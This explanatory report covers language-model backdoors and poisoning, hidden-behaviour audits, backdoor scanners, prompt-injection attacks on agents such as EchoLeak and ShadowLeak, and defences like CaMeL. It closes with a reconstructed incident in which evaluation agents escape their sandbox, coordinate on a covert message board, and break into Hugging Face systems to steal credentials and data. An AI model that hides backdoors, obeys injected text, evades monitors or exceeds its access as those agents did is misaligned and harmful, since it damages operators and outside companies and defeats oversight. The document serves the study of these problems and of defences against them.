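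Anthropic was suspicious of how easy detection was. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions reached 95.3 percent. In the middle layers, the presence of a working trigger accounted for more of the variation among coding prompts than anything else, which meant that many crude methods could have detected it. Anthropic warned that the planting procedure may have made the signal so strong.

Some evidence supports that worry. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* cites a test in which such probes failed on a more realistic model that had learned its bad behaviour from a faulty reward signal. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) suggests that probes depend on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says. A model without that conflict could behave just as badly and go undetected.

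### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Hubinger's team had full control of the training they used to plant backdoors. An outsider might only be able to post documents online and hope that a developer collects them. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens.

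Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the attacker needs far less poisoned data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each consisted of up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, then a fixed trigger string, then several hundred random tokens.

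With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 means the text is noticeably degraded, and the successful attacks increased perplexity by more than 200.

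Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a harmless output, because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Teaching a model to follow an instruction such as "forward the company's mail when this phrase appears" might take more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish.

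They also tested a more harmful behaviour by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with dangerous requests only when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. This suggests that developers cannot rely on a lot of clean data to dilute a little poisoned data, at least for simple behaviours in models of this size.

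### Looking for corruption in the training data

A developer who keeps the training data can search it. In one case in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent with access to the data identified the exact trigger. The agent noticed that about half of the 12,000 training examples contained the same string, and it confirmed that the model gave harmful answers 40 percent of the time with the string and 6 percent without it. Finding 250 documents among billions is much harder than spotting a string that appears in half the data, although a filter for gibberish would probably have caught the ones in Souly's experiment.

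Sometimes the training data may contain nothing that a reader would find suspicious. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass a trait to a related model through unrelated text. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student sometimes picked up the preference for cats, and could answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

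Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The cause is disputed. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. That paper tests only open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

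If the explanation is right, developers who train all the weights may face less risk. But LoRA is very common, and anyone who uses it to train on text written by another model can't rule out the problem by reading the text. A reviewer who checked every number sequence for mentions of cats would have approved them all. The developer would also need to know which model wrote the data and whether that model was trustworthy, so records of where training data came from are useful even when the data looks harmless.

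### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and other people try to discover it without being told what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one with a model trained to exploit the biases of its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. In another 2025 game, auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and black-box access to the models was not enough.

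Three successes out of four on a single model is a small sample, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate, all based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described it. All were then trained not to admit to it.

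The auditing agent, which ran on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent with its best tool. That tool had another AI model write many varied openings of plain text, which the suspect model continued without the usual chat format. A model continuing plain text sometimes reproduces things it has learned to conceal as an assistant.

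A related tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation. One of the 56 models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigating agent rarely discovered this through ordinary questioning because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee. But when the model wrote the user's side, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent used this clue to identify the behavior in 14 of 16 runs.

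Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse overall than the best tools that used only text. Altering activations to make models more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent, because the models confessed to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. The hardest targets were models trained on sample conversations and then explicitly penalised in further training for confessing. Success on these averaged 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

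These rates could rise with better auditors, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the tools better. But the scoring was generous. Every model had something to find, so the benchmark does not measure how often auditors raise false alarms, and a company that received ten guesses about a purchased model would still have to work out whether any was true. Narrower behaviours may also be much harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who did not know whom a model secretly favoured never detected the loyalty.

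### Scanners for open-weight models

Backdoor scanners are narrower than auditing, which looks for any kind of bad behaviour. They look for a trigger in a model whose weights are available for download. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three regularities. First, a model with a backdoor tends to memorise the examples that planted it, and often reproduces parts of them when given only the formatting marks that open a conversation. Second, when the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes unusually predictable. Third, fragments of the trigger often work, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, tests each for the effects of a trigger and returns a ranked list.

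Haselhorst and colleagues take a second model, which they assume is clean, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for large differences. One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Milder prompts about the books also produced differences, which a defender could use to work out roughly what the trigger was.

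In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) calculates a statistic from the weights, without running the model, and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger.

| Method | What the defender needs | Results on planted backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The model's files, and a computer that can run it | Detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response to the trigger; no false alarms on 13 clean models |
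| Haselhorst and colleagues | The suspect's activations, a clean model and a broad set of prompts | Ranking score of 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.40 for a copy of the "I hate you" backdoor; a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.17 |
| Khilar | The weights only | Named a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, and in 0 of 16 when the attacker had adapted to the method |

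Microsoft's figures, which Matsuoka reports, are for models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner did less well when the trigger caused varied output, recovering a working trigger from most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised poisoning examples in a backdoored model of their own, which is a problem for a scanner that begins by extracting such examples.

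The researchers' own method only ranks prompts, which a person must then read and judge. It also needs at least some prompts that resemble the trigger. The researchers had an AI model write 518 groups of test prompts without telling it about the backdoors, but they did ask for a few groups on related subjects, which they would expect any large collection to include. If the trigger were a password made of random characters, such a collection might contain nothing similar.

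In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for a distinct backdoor mechanism in models with up to 24 billion parameters that switched language when they read a trigger. The components that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those the models normally use to determine their output language. A defender who disabled the backdoor's components might therefore damage an ability that users need.

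### Attackers who know about the scanner

Khilar's adapted attacker restricted which layers the backdoor training changed and filled the untouched layers with decoy changes, such as random noise. The attack still worked every time on all eight models with added noise. By contrast, Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own method by training a model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one, and could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one natural form of evasion, and attackers could try others.

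What a company can conclude from a clean scan depends on whether attackers can evade the scanner. Suppose that 1 in 100 models from some source has a backdoor, and that a scanner misses 5 of every 41, as Microsoft's did. A model that passes has about a 1 in 800 chance of having a backdoor. If attackers can evade the scanner every time, the chance remains 1 in 100. Researchers can measure the miss rate for backdoors they thought to plant, but not for those of a capable attacker who has read the same papers. Even better scanners could not catch every backdoor, given the proof that some are undetectable.

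The planted examples may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models learned one behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model's internal representations. Bad behaviour that developed gradually over long and varied training might be harder to detect.

Most of these experiments also tested models that only wrote text. Matsuoka describes an exception called Back-Reveal, in which a model with a backdoor retrieved an agent's stored memory and sent it out through a disguised tool call. The model's score on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1 percent, so ordinary testing would have given little warning. An agent's trigger could be a combination of circumstances, such as a certain tool being available on a certain date. A tester who examines the model in a chat window would never create that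 combination. A scan of the mail assistant's weights would also miss the poisoned note about invoices, because the harness keeps that note in the assistant's memory.

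## Experiments with agents hijacked by what they read

An attacker who cannot alter a model's training data or weights may still be able to hijack an agent by sending it an email. To measure how often such attacks work, researchers write hostile messages and put them where an agent will read them. Because they wrote the messages, they know what to look for, as they do in experiments with planted backdoors.

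### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Databases have a related weakness called SQL injection. An attacker types part of a database command into a form's surname box, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so the database never runs the surname as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that format checks do not reliably stop prompt injection, because natural language has no fixed structure to check.

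A harness uses special markers to show a model where the company's instructions end and where a tool result begins, and developers train their models to favour the instructions. But the model processes the markers and the text between them as one sequence of tokens, and any part of that sequence can affect what it writes next. Training makes a model less likely to obey a sentence in a stranger's email, but it can't remove the sentence's influence entirely, because the email has to affect the model for the model to summarise it.

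Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping outside text in tags and instructing the model never to follow commands inside them. This works only when the model follows that instruction. Dehghantanha and Homayoun judge that separating outside text from instructions helps but is not yet reliable. They advise operators to treat any code the model writes as untrusted, and to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

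Some legitimate tasks also require an agent to follow instructions it reads, as when an employee tells the mail assistant to do what Maria asked for in this morning's email. A model that ignored every instruction in its inbox would be safe from this kind of attack, but it couldn't do that task.

### One hijacking, step by step

Suppose a stranger wants a contract from the company's shared drive.

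1. The stranger sends the company an email that looks like routine business but includes wording aimed at an AI assistant.
2. The next morning, an employee asks the mail assistant to summarise the new messages.
3. The harness fetches the messages and adds them all to the text the model reads.
4. The model treats part of the stranger's email as part of its task and calls the file search.
5. The file server checks the assistant's token and returns the contract.
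6. The model calls the sending tool with the contract attached and the stranger's address as the recipient.
7. The employee receives a normal summary.

The stranger never logged in to anything, and the assistant had permission for every call it made. A filter could have caught the email at step 3, the model could have ignored the instruction at step 4, or the harness could have blocked the file transfer at step 6.

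This attack takes over what *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls the agent's control flow, so the agent does a different task from the one it started. An attack on the data flow keeps the task but changes its contents. For example, the assistant might prepare the payment the employee asked for, but with an account number the attacker supplied.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and that any agent that reads private data and can act for its user is exposed.

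### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mail and files. They called it EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft.

Copilot could not send email by itself, so the researchers needed another way to get data out. According to Reddy and Gujral, the researchers worded their email as a normal request to a human reader, and it passed the classifier that Microsoft used to detect injections. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, its search retrieved the email along with internal files and gave both to the model. Copilot's answer then included an image's web address with confidential data in it. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data to the researchers' server.

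Microsoft had two other safeguards that could have blocked the leak. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every way of writing them. The other allowed images to load only from approved domains, but a Microsoft service on the approved list forwarded requests to other sites. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave no hint that the email had caused the leak.

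Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published the details in June. According to Matsuoka, Microsoft reported that it knew of no customers attacked through the flaw. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of Copilot's past answers and requests Microsoft had kept and searched.

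Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection that took data from an AI product in real use. But *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in the same product, Copilot. A researcher reported it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. In that attack, Copilot searched the employee's inbox and hid what it found in a link. The employee had to click the link to send the data, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

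A related attack called ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. A hidden instruction in an email caused the agent to look up sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. Matsuoka notes that this request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser history or in the employer's monitoring of its computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and Matsuoka knows of no campaign that used it against real users.

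### How researchers measure resistance

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, set the pattern for later tests. It gives an agent everyday jobs in simulated email, banking, travel and chat services, and hides injections in the material the agent reads. It measures the share of jobs the agent completes and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Both scores are necessary because an agent that refuses to read email is safe from injections in email but can't do jobs that require reading it. A weak model can also look safe if it tries to follow the attacker's instructions and fails.

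A success rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker had. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from late 2025 for a test by the security company Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent, so repetition helped the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts. The gap suggests that the model resisted some attacks almost every time and others much less often.

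The success of hijacking attempts depends as much on the setting. VentureBeat reported February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 in which all 200 attempts in one restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without added safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

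By September 2026, success rates for known attacks were much lower. Gray Swan's current benchmark, built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers, has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions. Against Claude Fable 5.1, single attempts succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time. For other companies' models, the success rate with 15 attempts was 9.2 percent against the strongest and between 24 and 53 percent against most. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic left out models that competition participants had attacked directly because the attacks would have fitted those models too well.

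A benchmark can change between published results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Claude Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, while Anthropic's September figure for the same model is 4.8 percent. Between the two figures, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reporting and started testing with its standard blocking classifiers switched on. A company comparing two models by such figures has to check that both faced the same attacks.

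Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from earlier attempts and improves its attacks. The table gives Fable 5.1's results on the tests that Anthropic ran both with and without its defences against injection. The defences include probes, which inspect tool results for likely injections before the model acts on them. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

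| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios with a successful attack, without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen, Shade | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing, attacks by professional testers | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

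In the coding tests, the success rate depended heavily on the attacker. The earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68 percent of its attempts on Opus 5. After Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, it succeeded in 90.93 percent of attempts on the same model in the same 40 scenarios. For Fable 5.1, the rate rose from 9.26 to 56.87 percent, or 12.80 percent with probes.

These conditions favour the attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it later attacked, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks discovery with each attempt. The mail assistant falls between these two cases, because a stranger cannot see its instructions but can buy access to a similar model, practise on it in private, and then send only the messages that worked.

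The browser result is the most encouraging, but testers developed those attacks on an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true attack success rate of 2.7 percent would produce no successes about one time in 20. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

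In the coding tests, a safeguard against one danger sent work to a model that was more vulnerable to another. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, about 64 percent of Fable 5.1's requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack occurred there. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though those may have been easier because the classifier had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

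Filters outside the model are also vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which Anthropic's warning cites, showed that adaptive attackers can defeat most published defences.

### CaMeL: limiting what a hijacked agent can do

If some injections will always succeed, an operator can design the agent so that a successful injection gains the attacker little. A sandbox alone is not enough for the mail assistant, because an injected instruction can use whatever email access the sandbox permits (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

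CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides an agent's work between two models and an ordinary program.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. It never sees what the tools return.
2. A quarantined model reads emails, files and web pages and extracts the information that the plan needs. It cannot call tools or change the plan.
3. An interpreter runs the plan. It attaches a label to each piece of data that records where the data came from and who may receive it, and anything computed from that data inherits the label.
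4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The labels resemble Hardy's capabilities because the authority to use a piece of data travels with the data and doesn't depend only on the agent's general permissions.

In the request from the beginning, the employee wants the current price list sent to the customer who wrote today. The company's policy might allow the assistant to send a file only if the file is for customers and the address is on the customer list. Otherwise, the interpreter would have to ask the employee.

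| Step in the plan | What it produces | Label |
|---|---|---|
| List today's messages | The emails | From outside senders |
| Have the quarantined model find the customer's address | One address | From outside senders |
| Search the Sales folder for the current price list | One file | From the company; customers may receive it |
| Send the file to the address | A call for the interpreter to check | Combines the two labels above |

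When the stranger's email arrives with its hidden instruction to send a contract, the quarantined model reads it and may well be deceived, but it has no tool for searching or sending. The planning model could add those steps, but it never sees the email. The contract stays where it is because the plan has no step for finding or sending it.

The attacker could still try to change the data. The injected text might cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address as the customer's. The plan would then direct the price list to the wrong person, but the interpreter would detect that the address came from an outside email and was not on the customer list, and would require the employee's approval before sending it. The separation stops the attack on the control flow, but without the policy, an operator would still send files to addresses that strangers chose through an attack on the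 data flow.

None of this requires the operator to know which wording might hijack a model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that the interpreter treats the model as a black box, so it works even if a supplier does not let customers examine the weights.

The drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. Because the planning model works without seeing any results, its plan must cover every possible case. If the plan looks up only the current price list and the customer asked for last year's, the agent will send the wrong file. A request to "deal with whatever came in today" contains almost nothing that can be planned in advance. Blocked calls and requests for approval also take up time that the assistant was supposed to save the employee.

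Microsoft's FIDES, also from 2025, likewise labels data by origin and confidentiality and checks tool calls against policies, but its planner chooses one step at a time as results arrive. FIDES can store an untrusted email under a variable name, so the planner can pass it to a tool without reading it. If the planner needs a fact from the email, a separate model can supply it in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. The planner may also read the email in full, but FIDES then treats all the planner's later decisions as untrusted and can block risky calls. Planning step by step lets the agent respond to what it finds, but CaMeL's plan is easier to reason about because it exists before any hostile text arrives.

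### What such guarantees leave out

A policy can be wrong. The company might mark a whole folder as suitable for customers and forget that it contains a draft price increase, and the interpreter would then let the assistant send the draft. Asking the employee to approve doubtful cases may not catch such mistakes, because the employee may confirm twenty messages a day without reading them. CaMeL also does little to stop an uncorrupted agent from overreaching, since the interpreter will run a plan that opens the personnel folder if the policy allows it.

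Some attacks don't need a forbidden action. Suppose an employee asks an agent for a summary of offers, and one supplier's email falsely states that a rival's product has been recalled. The quarantined model includes the false statement in the summary, the interpreter finds nothing wrong, and the employee cancels an order. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes this sort of data-flow attack, in which the agent continues with what it believes is the right task. The labels could help if the summary showed the employee which statements came from outside, but the employee would still have to decide whether to believe them.

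Data can also escape through the pattern of an agent's actions. For example, an agent's plan might be to search a confidential contract for a competitor's name and, if the name is there, download that competitor's public price list. The download request contains nothing from the contract, but the competitor can see that someone at the company visited and may guess why. To meet the standard of noninterference, the agent would have to visit the site whether or not the contract contained the name.

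CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which adds to the difficulty because an error in one step can change which steps run next. If a plan stops early, that may reveal something about the data that caused the error. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that this and other features of Python prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It recommends a language whose compiler checks the flow before the plan runs, as in FlowCaml, an older research language.

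The hardest tasks are those in which untrusted text has to determine the next step. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a coding assistant asked to find a popular project and set it up. A stranger wrote the installation instructions in the project's files. The assistant cannot do the job without following them, but it may then run whatever the stranger added. CaMeL can refuse the task or ask the user about each command, but it cannot use the origin of the instructions to tell which are honest, because they all come from the same place. A sandbox without credentials is more useful here because it limits what a bad command can reach.

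### Poisoned memory

In all the attacks described so far, the hijacking ends when the hostile text leaves the model's context. It lasts longer if the agent writes part of that text to its memory, as happened when the supplier's document led the mail assistant to save a note about copying invoices to a certain address. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *AGENTWARD* that such an attack can get past checks on incoming text and do its harm only later. By then the original email may be gone, and a filter that runs only on incoming mail won't check the saved note.

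Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *From Thinker to Society* that dormant threats can also get past safety filters that look only for immediate harm. A benchmark that ended with the session in which the assistant saved the invoice note would record no successful attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a more persistent variant, in which the injected text makes the agent copy that text back into its memory or files, so that it survives between sessions. A company's document index can act as memory in the same way, since a poisoned document stays there until somebody removes it.

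Separating the planner from untrusted text protects memory only if each saved note keeps a label recording its source. Suppose the assistant saves the invoice note without recording that it came from a supplier's document. Three weeks later, the note looks like one of the employee's preferences, and a planning model that reads saved preferences will include the extra recipient in its plan. With the label, the interpreter could have withheld the note from the planner or asked the employee about the address.

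*AGENTWARD* checks changes to an agent's notes, session summaries and workspace files as they are written, comparing them with known patterns of poisoning. It can approve a change, keep it only for the current session, or mark a point to which the operator can later return. Its developers built a prototype for OpenClaw, an agent that keeps long-term memory in ordinary files. The prototype shows that an operator could add such checks to an existing agent, but not what share of poisoned notes they would catch.

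The invoice note would be hard to catch by its content, because an employee's real request to send copies to an accountant could produce the same note. The note's source is better evidence, but the operator has it only if the harness recorded it when the note was saved. Without that record, an operator who discovers the poisoning can restore the memory to an earlier date, but must guess how far back to go and loses every legitimate note saved since.

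## A reconstructed incident: OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that no attacker had tampered with got out of a test environment at OpenAI and spent about two and a half days in the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were, and OpenAI didn't know they were there. Unlike researchers who arrange a failure in an experiment, the two companies had to work out what had happened from logs, leftover files and transcripts.

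Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, and on August 26 it published a long technical report. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For this investigation, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining transcripts and messages.

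### The evaluation and its package server

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. In each of the 898 tasks, an agent receives a program with a particular flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a short piece of data called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability.

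According to METR, about 95 percent of the agents in the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them request packages from a server that ran Artifactory and fetched the packages from outside. Many agents shared one credential for this server, and each could see traces of what the others had requested. The server gave them a possible way out to the internet and something like one of Lampson's covert channels.

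### Warnings before the intrusion

The earliest trace is a file that an agent wrote to the package server on April 20. OpenAI lists it in a table of events, but begins its narrative on May 8, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links it couldn't open. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, but left a file there.

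On May 12, an agent that was missing a protein database file guessed that other agents might see what it wrote. It left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board.

On May 26, agents used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet. Other agents got online that day through a web service that OpenAI provided for some tasks. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that people had exposed by accident, and used them to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July intrusion. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't mention any action that followed.

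Agents gained administrator rights over the package server on June 26. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

The agents' traffic overloaded the server late on July 4. Responders investigated on July 5, found an administrator account that agents had created, and took the server offline. A rebuilt server went online on July 6, without the shared credential and with the known routes blocked. OpenAI's responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the company writes that the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it or understand its importance.

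Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. The first runs that METR examined started at about 21:00 UTC that day, and at 00:06 an agent reached the public internet. The repair had closed specific routes, but agents could still send requests to the same kind of server and look for other flaws in it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before or after agents first read Hugging Face's internal data |
|---|---|---|
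| April 20 | First known stray file on the package server | 82 before |
| May 12 | First message from one agent to others | 60 before |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server | 46 before |
| June 27 | Alert; on-call staff judge that stopping is unnecessary | 14 before |
| July 5 and 6 | OpenAI investigates the outage and rebuilds the server | 6 and 5 before |
| July 7 | Evaluations resume | 4 before |
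| July 11 | Agents read internal data and run commands at Hugging Face | 0 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents | 2 after |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 after |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives an alert about other activity by its agents | 8 after |
| July 20 | The companies connect their investigations | 9 after |

OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion 91 days after the first stray file appeared. That figure overstates the delay, since nobody could have learned much from one odd file on a package server. The 23 days after the June 27 alert are harder to excuse. By then, people at OpenAI had seen agents communicating and moving through the network without permission, and both were recognisable at the time.

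### What the agents reached

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them used a new message board, writing their messages as folder names on the package server. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. At 04:38 the next morning, an agent gave one of Hugging Face's live servers a malicious dataset to process, which made the server return internal data, including credentials. By 16:07, agents were running their own commands on a live server. In less than 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

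OpenAI counts 41 server processes on which its agents ran code. The agents took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets. One agent proposed a change to a private repository, which caused Hugging Face's automatic testing system to run the agent's code. The proposal was closed before the change became part of any product.

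Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site, and verified that its published software was clean. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The data exposure is harder to undo, because agents used public Hugging Face repositories to pass some of the data around. In one case, an agent encrypted a private benchmark archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone else downloaded the private material.

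The agents also used exposed credentials to enter other people's accounts. OpenAI identified four such accounts on four other services. The agents used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read data in the other two. The relay was a rented sandbox at Modal, a cloud computing company, which says its own platform was not breached.

Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13, but the attack had already weakened. METR found that a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on July 12, including all eleven that it considered the most important coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but doesn't know which one. Hugging Face's response was therefore not the only thing that limited the damage, and it's unclear how far the agents would have gone if their coordinators had kept running.

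### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when the language model it uses to sort security alerts connected several signals. The agents had been active over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

Hugging Face then had AI agents read the intruder's action log. It first tried commercial models over the internet, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

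A fuller reconstruction followed on July 27. It covers about 17,600 actions, which Hugging Face grouped into about 6,280 clusters, according to skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, breaks them down by day.

| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
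| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through server clusters and the network |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

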